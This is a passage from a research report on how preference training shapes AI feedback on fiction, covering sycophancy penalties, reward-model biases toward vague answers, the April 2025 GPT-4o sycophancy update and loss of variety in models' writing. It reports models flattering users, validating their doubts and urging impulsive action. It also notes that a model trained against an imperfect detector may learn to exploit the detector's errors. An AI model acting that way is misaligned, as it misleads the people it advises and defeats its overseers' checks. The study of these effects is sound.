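or zero, if this comes out negative. Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among the starting model's agreeing replies and m₀ the average among its other replies. Of all models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did, this penalty produces the one closest to the ordinary result of preference training. It should therefore preserve as much as possible of what the training achieved.

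The same calculation works for flattery. In the first example, m₁ ÷ m₀ is about 2.72, so λ is 0.5, the same as the lead that flattering critiques had. Subtracting λ keeps their share at 30 percent. In the example with mild and absurd flattery, λ is about 0.29, even though the average flattering critique already scored less than an honest one. The share does not fall below 30 percent in either case, because the penalty only cancels the increase and does not correct habits from earlier training.

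Calculating a separate penalty for every request would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all requests. They did not test it, but *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* had already presented a similar method, which detects markers of sycophancy inside the reward model and lowers the score accordingly. This reduced sycophantic behaviour in several open models.

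Every version of the penalty needs a reliable way to detect the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement is often implicit, and that training against an imperfect detector may teach a model to exploit the detector's mistakes. Detection is harder for fiction. Their penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so the equivalent for a critique would apply only when the praise is undeserved. A detector that flagged all praise would also discourage a model from telling the writer of the butcher's story that Ruth's talk of meat prices works.

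### Why a vague answer can win

Preference training could also encourage generic feedback if reward models score vague answers too highly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, and whether they also overvalue length, list formatting, jargon and sycophancy.

To separate the effect of vagueness from other differences between answers, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to be vaguer, then rewrite the vague version to be specific again. They compared the two rewrites. Because GPT-4o had rewritten both, changes that come from rewriting in general should largely cancel out. The researchers made 100 such pairs for each feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human verdict.

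The researchers scored the pairs with four open reward models and also asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as model judges. They calculated two figures:

- **Skew** is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the answer with more of the feature.
- **Miscalibration** is the percentage of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human verdict.

A model can have the same skew toward vaguer answers as people do and still disagree with them about individual pairs. If each chose the vaguer answer in half the pairs, for example, they could disagree about every pair.

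#### The results for vagueness

The reward models scored the vaguer answer higher about 61 percent of the time. Their miscalibration, or rate of disagreement with human verdicts, was above 50 percent, which is worse than choosing at random. The model judges also chose vague answers far more often than people did.

One pair of answers addressed how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions. The specific answer discussed a few technical developments in some depth. The vague one covered eight aspects, from data to future prospects, under separate headings but said little about any of them. People preferred the specific answer, but the reward models scored the vague one higher. A critique that makes one safe remark under each of four headings, for pacing, dialogue, character and theme, has much the same form. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may escape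 criticism because they are harder to prove false. A remark such as "The pacing could be tighter" is almost impossible to refute, whereas a specific claim, such as that the letter ruins the ending, can be wrong.

The evidence for vagueness is narrower than for the other features. The vagueness questions were all about research on language processing, where precision is clearly a virtue, and nothing in the study asked for feedback on fiction. Because the questions needed expertise, the three human judges for vagueness were the researchers themselves, who may have disliked vagueness more than ordinary raters would.

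The models' preferences may partly come from small imbalances in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of two answers used list formatting, human raters had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time, compared with 54.4 percent for jargon. On the rewritten pairs, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of a feature (an average correlation of −0.12 across the five features), while reward models were more likely to choose it (+0.36). A reward model may therefore learn to treat a feature that often accompanies good answers as a sign of quality.

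#### Model judges and flattery

To test sycophancy, the researchers wrote questions that contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" They made the answers more agreeable by having GPT-4o validate the user's perspective and echo the user's language, without overdoing it.

The model judges preferred the more agreeable answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people, so raters' vanity cannot be the whole explanation for sycophancy. The people in this test were online workers judging answers to someone else's question, so they had no reason to feel flattered. An author judging praise of her own novel might well choose differently.

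Developers also use models to supply preference judgments. Replacing human raters with the judges in this test would probably have made the problem worse, although Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from models or explicit rules could avoid human raters' biases.

Unlike the model judges, the reward models chose the more agreeable answer slightly less often than people did, although their choices differed from people's on 40.6 percent of pairs. This test therefore gives no clear sign that training against those reward models would favour agreement more than training directly on people's judgments.

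#### Repairing the reward model with counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models by adding counterexamples to their training data. They selected comparisons in which neither answer showed the unwanted feature, then used GPT-4o to add it to the answer that raters had rejected. For vagueness, they trained the reward model on 1,000 new pairs in which the rater's original choice was preferred to a vaguer version of the rejected answer.

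Average miscalibration across the five features fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and the average difference in skew between models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. But most of the improvement came from two features, as the changes in percentage points show:

| Feature | Skew | Miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
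|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The repair clearly worked for vagueness. For sycophancy, it made reward models choose agreeable answers less often, but they had already chosen such answers less often than people did, so the repair moved them further from human judgments. This increase in miscalibration was small enough to be due to chance.

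Human verdicts are also a questionable standard for judging sycophancy. If people pick the more agreeable of two critiques half the time, a reward model that never picked it would score badly on miscalibration but might help train a model that gives writers better advice. For critiques, a more useful test would compare the reward model's choices with the judgments of people who had studied the story closely.

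### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that its changes weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". A signal can stop preventing sycophancy just because it is given less weight, even if it is still in use. In a hypothetical example, the main signal scores flattering critiques 0.4 lower than honest ones, while user ratings score them 0.8 higher. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight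 and user ratings have the rest, flattering critiques score 0.16 lower overall, and training makes them rarer. If the main signal's weight drops to 60 percent, they score 0.08 higher, and training makes them more common.

User ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts, which Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most sycophancy. For example, a novelist who clicks thumbs-up on a glowing critique is rating praise of her own book.

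User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". But users responded well to it in A/B tests, which give different users different versions, and this persuaded OpenAI to go ahead. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had no specific test for excessive friendliness. If users like flattery, a test of whether they like the new model will not detect the flattery.

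In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training and its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. It later said that problems with a model's behaviour would be grounds for blocking a release.

The episode is good evidence that changes to preference training can make a widely used model more flattering in a single update. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up ratings were responsible, because OpenAI made several changes at once, and The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's memory feature strengthened the effect. The explanation also comes from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot test it by retraining the model with one change at a time.

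### Whether users rate flattery higher

Experiments outside the companies also find that people often approve of sycophantic answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments about personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either sided with them or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o. In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9 percent higher. They also trusted the sycophantic model 6 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more willing to use it again for similar questions.

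Participants described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as they did the other model, so many of them probably did not recognize the flattery. In a later version, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants.

However, in the second experiment, the researchers instructed the non-flattering model to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of condemnation. A tactful editor who pointed out a serious flaw in a novel might get a better reception.

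In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant and then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Developers may therefore get different answers if they ask raters which critique they like rather than which would help them revise.

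Some participants in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) appreciated an assistant's compliments, but others lost trust in one that always agreed. One compared it to a "yes man", and several complained that it did not improve their arguments. These are individual comments, so they do not show how common such reactions are.

#### Accuracy costs approval, but extra flattery earns none

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. The default version had no special instructions, another was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still ended with the right answer on 82 percent of questions, compared with 60 percent for the default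 and 9 percent for the strongly sycophantic version.

The instructions also affected feedback on people's work. When Naveed and Fain repeated the test with texts the user liked or disliked, the default version's comments on liked texts became more positive in 95 percent of the comparisons that were not ties. The accurate version's comments did so in 65 percent, still above chance.

Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, the accurate version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. Participants also rated the accurate version as less respectful than any of the others. But neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the default on any of these ratings. The default may already have been agreeable enough that more flattery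 made no difference. If so, user ratings would give a developer a clear reason to keep the existing flattery but little reason to add more.

The experiment cannot show whether participants disliked being told they were wrong or only the way the accurate version said it. If tone was the problem, a developer could train a model to give the same criticism more gently, but if people dislike the criticism itself, training on their ratings will keep teaching the model to avoid it.

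In a separate study closer to editorial feedback, Naveed and Fain had 198 people write two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about a noisy neighbour, get comments from one of the four versions, and revise the emails themselves. People with the accurate version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the default and 7 for the mildly sycophantic version. Scores from a model judge rose slightly in every group, with no significant difference in final quality. Short complaints may contain too little to correct for honest criticism to make a visible difference. Naveed and Fain report ratings of the assistant only for the policy discussions, so it is unclear whether the people writing emails minded the franker comments.

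## Whether training also gives models a taste for conventional prose

Training could make a model write conventionally, and it could also give the model a taste for conventional prose, meaning a tendency to choose it or score it above other kinds when judging someone else's writing. There is good evidence for the first effect, but only the second would bias feedback directly. A model with this taste would list Ruth's talk of meat prices among the faults of the butcher's story, while a model that only writes conventionally might praise the meat prices and do damage mainly when it suggested replacements for the author's sentences. People's writing and taste can differ in the same way, since an author who writes formula romances for a living may prefer to read Virginia Woolf.

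### Typicality bias

Raters who prefer familiar text could teach a model to write conventionally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, assume that the score an answer earns from raters has two main parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_base(y|x)

The first part is how well the answer does its job. The second stands in for familiarity, because a pretrained model gives a high probability to text that resembles its training data. The weight α is the strength of the typicality bias. Putting this score into the formula for the result of preference training gives

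π⋆(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^(1 + αβ) · exp(β · r_true(x, y))

where β is the tilt strength, as before. (Zhang and colleagues use β for the penalty on moving away from the starting model, which is the inverse of the tilt strength, so their exponent is 1 + α/β.)

Suppose a pretrained model would end the butcher's story with a reconciliation 60 percent of the time. The other 40 percent of the time, Ruth asks what Joan got for the building and tells her she was robbed. Suppose also that the two endings are equally good. If α is 0.5 and β is 2, the exponent is 2, so 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, or 0.69 and 0.31 after rescaling to add up to 1. With no typicality bias, the shares would stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

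Rare endings lose the largest share of their probability. If the model had four equally good endings with probabilities of 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent, the same exponent would turn them into about 83, 14, 2 and 0.6 percent. A rare ending has to be much better than a common one to avoid this loss. With α at 0.5, the odds between the 5 percent ending and the 60 percent one stay the same only if raters who ignored familiarity would choose the rarer ending 78 percent of the time.

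Zhang and colleagues estimated α using HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from one pretrained model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from another.

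These numbers can't be used directly in the formula, because they are based on the average probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The answers were also ordinary assistant replies, not fiction. And one of two equally correct answers may be clearer or better organized. If clear answers are also more probable, some of the estimated bias toward the familiar is a reasonable preference for clarity.

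The argument applies to critiques as well as stories, although Zhang and colleagues did not test them. "The pacing drags in the middle" is a far more probable sentence than a remark about a buyer's letter on a shop counter. If hurried raters find the two about equally good, training will make the first more common. Typicality bias could therefore produce stock advice even in a model with no taste for conventional fiction.

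### Where in training the variety goes

If typicality bias were the main reason models write alike, most of the loss of variety should come during preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* with 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed.

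Olmo 3 has several lines of models. For the Think line, the developers fine-tuned the pretrained model on about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning written by two other models. They made the Instruct line by fine-tuning the fine-tuned Think model again, on answers from a wider range of sources. For the RL-Zero models, they applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. The table gives the average change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

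| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

In both of the first two lines, supervised fine-tuning removed the most variety. Raters' typicality bias cannot explain that directly, because this stage came before any comparison between answers. It might explain it indirectly, if the models that wrote the training examples had already lost variety during their own preference training. Preference training did remove much of the variety from the Instruct line, which had more variety left. Karouzos and colleagues note that an earlier study of narrative writing found the steepest drop at preference training, so which stage removes the most variety seems to depend on the training data as well as the method.

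Short stories lost more variety than most kinds of text. The pretrained model's 16 stories for a prompt varied about as much as 6.9 entirely different stories would, while the trained models' stories varied about as much as 2.6. A model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97 percent of the time. If that judge is reliable, a writer with a single prompt is better off with a trained model, despite the lost variety.

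### One model as writer and as judge

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested whether the training that changes what models write also changes what they prefer. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training without a reward model. OLMo-2 also had a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They used every version as both a writer and a judge.

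The models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. The researchers then ran each story through the pretrained model from the other family and recorded the probability it gave to each next token. A token's surprise is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. A story's score is its average surprise, so predictable stories have low scores.

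The models judged 200 pairs of stories from the other family. Because a pretrained model may not follow instructions, the researchers showed the model two stories, A and B, followed by an unfinished sentence about which was "more creative" or "better", instead of asking for a verdict. They recorded the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as the next token and averaged the results over both orders of the stories. They then estimated how much a judge's probability of choosing a story changed with each extra nat of surprise, for stories of equal length. A negative figure means the judge favoured predictable stories.

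To check that each judge was capable of the task, they also had it choose between stories and copies with the words shuffled. The last two columns of the table show how often it chose the intact story.

| Version | Surprise of its stories | Change in choice per nat ("better") | Intact story chosen as "better" | Intact story chosen as "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, pretrained | 1.915 nats | −5.7 points | 100% | 95% |
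| OLMo-2, SFT | 9.2% lower | −4.8 points | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, DPO | 7.0% lower | −6.4 points | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, final | 7.7% lower | −6.9 points | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr, pretrained | 2.105 nats | +2.4 points | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr, SFT | 24.9% lower | +2.3 points | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr, DPO | 24.0% lower | +7.6 points | 98% | 40% |

The stories became more predictable in both families. For Zephyr, the typical probability of the next token rose from about 12 to 21 percent. When an outside model scored the stories, nearly all of the change came at supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which agrees with the results for Olmo 3. Preference training (DPO) had a subtler effect, which appeared when the researchers scored the stories with each family's own fully trained model and compared the scores with those from its pretrained model. By this measure, the stories became steadily more familiar from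 one stage to the next, including from SFT to DPO. Part of the increase came from general chatbot style, and part was particular to the family.

The judges hardly changed in the same direction. OLMo-2's preference for predictable stories rose from 5.7 to 6.9 percentage points per nat, while Zephyr's moved the other way. The stories in an average pair differed by about 0.4 nats, so OLMo-2's increase adds roughly half a percentage point to its chance of choosing the more predictable one.

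With only ten prompts, the experiment could have missed a modest shift. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculate that training could have increased the preference for the predictable story by as much as 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 on the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2's pretrained version already favored the predictable story by about 2.5 points on an average pair, so training could have doubled that preference undetected. Each pair also compared stories from two different training stages, so a judge that favored later-stage stories for some other reason would appear to favor predictable ones. The researchers therefore make no claim about whether the trained judges favor more or less predictable stories.

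#### When "more creative" stops working

Training had a much larger effect on the judges' response to the word "creative". Both pretrained models nearly always chose an intact story over its scrambled copy when the sentence was about which was more creative. None of the trained versions did so reliably, and most tended to choose whichever text was labelled A. Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled text 87 percent of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as a synonym for "unusual". Every version passed the same check when the word was "better".

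Some trained judges also became more likely to choose the longer story. None of the judges was good at noticing when a story had been written for a different prompt, and they chose the story that fitted the prompt only 50 to 70 percent of the time. This is discouraging for feedback, which depends on working out what the writer was attempting.

#### How far the result carries

The models were small by current standards, and the researchers cut every story at 220 tokens, sometimes mid-sentence. The surprise score measures wording, so a story with a stock plot could score as unpredictable if its sentences were odd enough. Choosing between two stories also differs from giving writing advice, because a judge with no preference for predictable stories could still recommend conventional changes to all of them.

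In a follow-up experiment, Nik Khah and Bahreini struggled to get pairs of stories from Zephyr's final version that differed in predictability but not in quality. Asking for an improbable story made no difference. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, made the stories less predictable but also made some incoherent. In one, a map showed a river and later did not. They also selected stories that happened to be less predictable, but two of the four they examined had failures of logic. When the researchers compared eight pairs without knowing which story was more predictable, they preferred the more predictable story in six of them. A judge that favours predictable stories may therefore just be favouring coherent ones. To show that a model has an undue preference for conventional stories, a researcher needs unconventional stories that are also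 good.

### Judges, readers and professional writers

Studies of fully trained judges suggest a stronger taste. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 human-written stories from the Reddit forum WritingPrompts and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human readers and a large open model scored all the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, with the authorship hidden. The table gives the averages for five of these qualities.

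| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

The judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all eleven qualities, while the readers did so only on elaboration and authenticity. The judge gave every AI story full marks on six qualities, including originality, so those scores could not be used to tell one AI story from another.

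On the human stories, where its scores varied more, the judge still agreed poorly with the readers. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge's creativity scores tracked its elaboration scores most closely and were unrelated to its surprise scores, whereas the readers associated creativity with novelty, originality and surprise. A model that equates creativity with elaboration would presumably advise writers to add things, as ChatGPT did with "The Ninch".

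The judge also gave lower scores to stories it found harder to predict, most clearly for originality and novelty. But the readers tended weakly the same way on most qualities, so the lower scores may partly be a sensible response to muddled writing.

These results are compatible with the experiment on OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much a preference grew during training, while Tutone and colleagues measured the preferences of one finished model. A taste that came from pretraining would appear in the second study but not in the first. The studies also made different comparisons. AI stories are more predictable than Reddit stories, but they also have fewer mistakes and more polish, and the judge could have been rewarding any of these. Tutone and colleagues used only one judge, and the models and people wrote to different prompts, so the result could also have other explanations.

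#### Whose taste counts

General readers' preferences may be the wrong standard for a novelist who wants to interest an editor. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), model judges and non-expert readers both tended to rate AI stories as more creative than human ones, while experts favoured the human stories. The experts' ratings correlated with surprise and diversity, and the other two groups' ratings with the complexity of the vocabulary, such as the number of different words.

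Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, found a similar split between expert and non-expert judges. They had 28 writers from master's programs in creative writing compete with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from instructions and examples in a prompt, the experts preferred the human version 82.7 percent of the time. The 131 non-experts preferred the AI version.

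This matters for training as well as evaluation. If developers hire raters whose taste resembles the non-experts', preference training will reward prose that experts reject, even if every rater reads carefully. The model would seem to have bad taste because it had accurately learned the raters' preferences.

A model's literary judgments can also depend on things other than the prose. *New research shows everyone prefers human writers, including AI!* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, describes an experiment in which Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin asked 556 people and a panel of models which of two texts better captured a given style. Both groups favoured whichever text was labelled as human-written, even when the label was false. Tutone and colleagues used no labels, so this bias cannot explain their result, but a writer who mentions that she wrote every word herself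 may get more favourable feedback.

### Other reasons for conventional feedback

A model could repeat "show, don't tell" because the advice is common in its training text, without preferring conventional prose. The same model might well choose the sentence about Joan's casserole over the scene that dramatizes one Sunday. None of the studies above compared a model's advice with its choices, which would be a simple way to tell whether it prefers conventional prose or only repeats common advice.

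#### Elias and the lighthouse

Fine-tuning examples are another possible cause, and in one case a few of them may have had a large influence. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI write 20,000 stories from prompts such as "Write a story." Of these, 88.3 percent contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51 percent of the stories, "keeper" in 48 percent and the name Elias in 26.5 percent.

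The name Elias is about 900 times as common in these stories as in contemporary published novels, and is also rare on the web. The researchers could look for the name's source only in the training data of Olmo 3, which is public. Of the 78,958 stories used after pretraining, 3,053 contained one of the 11 words. Stories containing these words made up 3 percent of the stories used in supervised fine-tuning, 8 percent of those in preference training and 11 percent of those in reinforcement learning. Even in this material, Elias appeared only about a fiftieth as often as in the models' stories.

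Typicality bias in its simplest form makes a model's most probable choices even more probable, so it should lead to a common name, not Elias. It could explain the choice better than it seems to, because a name that is rare on the web may be more likely in a reply to a bare request for a story. But the case suggests that a small number of examples can shape a model's defaults far more than their number would imply. If that is also true of critiques, a few thousand samples with the same headings and advice could be enough to make a model's own critiques follow that pattern.

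#### Safety training

Hamilton and Mimno found that much of the fiction in Olmo 3's later training was fan fiction about copyrighted characters, and some of it was adult or crude. They speculate that models learn to avoid such material and write safer things instead, including gentle stories about lighthouse keepers and clockmakers, but they leave the idea for future research. A researcher could check for a similar tendency in feedback by looking for advice to soften cruelty or make characters more likeable.

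Earlier work is broadly consistent with this. Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, compared three OpenAI models and found that gpt-3.5-turbo, the newest and most heavily trained, wrote the most repetitive stories. He suspected that its developers had overdone the training meant to make it safe and helpful, but the models differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't confirm this.

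#### Bare prompts

Requests like "Write a story" give a model no details, so they may exaggerate how similar its writing is. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which prompts accounted for more of the differences in originality than models did. But detailed prompts don't remove the problem. In 2024, Hamilton used prompts that varied the type of story and the supposed author's education, ethnicity and gender, and gpt-3.5-turbo still kept using the same names.

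In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open models write 1.1 million poems, each with a specified form and subject. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 percent of its poems. The most frequent 1 percent of content words accounted for 46 to 62 percent of content-word appearances across poems, compared with 25 percent in a much smaller collection of published poetry. Among the forms, haiku were the most alike and couplets the least.

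Because a request for feedback always comes with a manuscript, critiques should vary more than stories written from a bare prompt. But in the case of "The Ninch", three different drafts got much the same list of advice.

### Whether the narrowing can be undone

Some variety remains. Each model that Matthews and Hamilton tested used at least 3,794 different words in rhymes, although it relied on a small fraction of them. Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model for several answers along with their probabilities recovered about two-thirds of the pretrained model's variety in creative writing. The method worked better with larger models, which may be why asking Zephyr for an improbable story had no effect. However, Karouzos and colleagues recovered almost none of the lost variety when they stopped the Think models from reasoning before answering. They concluded that training causes the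 loss and that prompting alone cannot fix it.

Further training can bring the variety of a model's answers closer to that of people's. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two answers to the same question coincide, and divided the figure for a model by the figure for people. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people are, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices as people. On questions from three large social surveys, three of four small models started with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After supervised fine-tuning on enough real responses, all four came close to 1. For programming problems, they compared how similar two solutions were. Some models started out more varied than people and others less, and fine-tuning moved both kinds toward the human level.

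So supervised fine-tuning does not always narrow a model. It seems to have narrowed Olmo 3's Think line because the examples came from only two sources. Surveys and code differ greatly from fiction, but Chakrabarty and Dhillon's contest offers some evidence about style. After the models were fine-tuned on the complete works of the writers they were imitating, the experts switched to preferring the AI version, choosing it 62 percent of the time.

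Fine-tuning of this kind makes a model's output more like its training examples. A model trained on thousands of editors' letters might learn to give opinions of a manuscript that vary as much as editors' opinions do. If the editors all disliked stories in which characters talk about other things instead of their feelings, the model would also learn that dislike.

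## How the feedback affects people who judge the work

A writer can discard a bad critique, but a juror, a publisher's reader or a developer's rater who reads the same critique may let its mistakes affect their verdict, and the writer may never learn why the story failed. People who judge long texts also miss a great deal on their own, though, so a critique could improve their verdicts.

### Critiques that helped people find flaws

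*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) tested whether critiques help people notice faults. Paid labelers received a passage, such as a short story or a news article, with a summary of one aspect of it, and listed every fault they could find in the summary. Half of the time they also saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. Some summaries came from a model, some from people doing their best, and some from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw in them.

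Labelers who saw the critiques found the hidden flaw 45 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for those who did not. They also rated the model's summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71 percent of the assisted labelers' criticisms valid, compared with 73 percent of the others', so assistance did not make labelers noticeably more gullible. But assisted labelers made more criticisms, and invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

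Most of the extra faults were minor, although labelers found more major ones too. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could detect flaws they did not mention in their critiques, so a judge should not assume an ending works because a critique doesn't mention it. The labelers could also check each summary against a passage, and a juror reading a story has nothing equivalent.

The largest body of evidence on assisted judgment comes from scientific peer review. Like judges of fiction, peer reviewers read long texts with too little time, give a score with reasons, and often disagree. The main difference is that reviewers can check much of what makes a paper good, such as whether an experiment supports its conclusion, while judges of fiction rely far more on personal responses such as boredom and suspense.

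Peer reviewers could use help finding flaws. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), in which about half of the 44,831 reviews, chosen at random, received private comments from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system suggested ways to make vague remarks specific, pointed to passages the reviewer might have overlooked, and flagged rude language. When one reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?", the system pointed out that the submitted paper already reported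 results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to one about Llama 3.

Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6 percent updated their reviews, compared with 9.4 percent of the control group. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the updated review in 89 of 100 cases, though the sample included only reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. The comments did not significantly affect the average change in scores or the acceptance rate, which was 32.3 percent for papers with selected reviews and 30.8 percent for the rest.

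The comments improved how reviewers explained their verdicts without noticeably changing the verdicts. This is probably because the system commented on the review and not the paper, did not propose new criticisms, and gave its comments after the reviewer had chosen a score. A juror who reads a critique before forming an opinion of the story is much more exposed to influence.

### What the judge looks at

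A critique draws a judge's attention to some parts of a work and away from others. In peer review, models and human experts tend to focus on different things. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) compared human and model reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2025. The human reviewers wrote more about a paper's scientific framing and how to revise it, while the models' reviews contained more explanation and more explicitly structured arguments. Prompting the model to consider an expert's concerns, such as the importance of the problem, narrowed some gaps but mostly strengthened the model's existing tendencies.

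Some evidence suggests that human reviewers have also begun to focus on the same parts of a paper as model-written reviews do. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) cites research by Ghosh, Saim and Jiang in which more than half of the weaknesses in model-written reviews came from the appendix, the supplementary material at the end of a paper. In a sample of reviews submitted to ICLR, the share of weaknesses that came from the appendix rose from 11.3 percent for the 2026 conference to 27.6 percent for 2027. Reviewers may be imitating the model-written reviews or submitting text that models wrote. Some of these weaknesses could be important, but reviewers have limited time, and discussing the appendix leaves less of it for the main argument.

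A critique of fiction can also spoil the experience the juror is supposed to judge. Once she has read that the buyer's letter gives away the sale, she can no longer find out whether she would have guessed it herself. She may notice the letter only because of the critique and then agree that it is too obvious. If the writer was aiming for dread rather than surprise, she will also read the quarrel with the wrong question in mind.

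### Anchoring

*Anchoring* is people's tendency to make judgments close to a value they have already seen. *The LLM Effect* (2024) tested for it by having experts label transcripts with and without a model's suggestions. On average, their labels matched the model's 43.9 percent of the time when they worked alone and 71.5 percent when they saw its suggestions.

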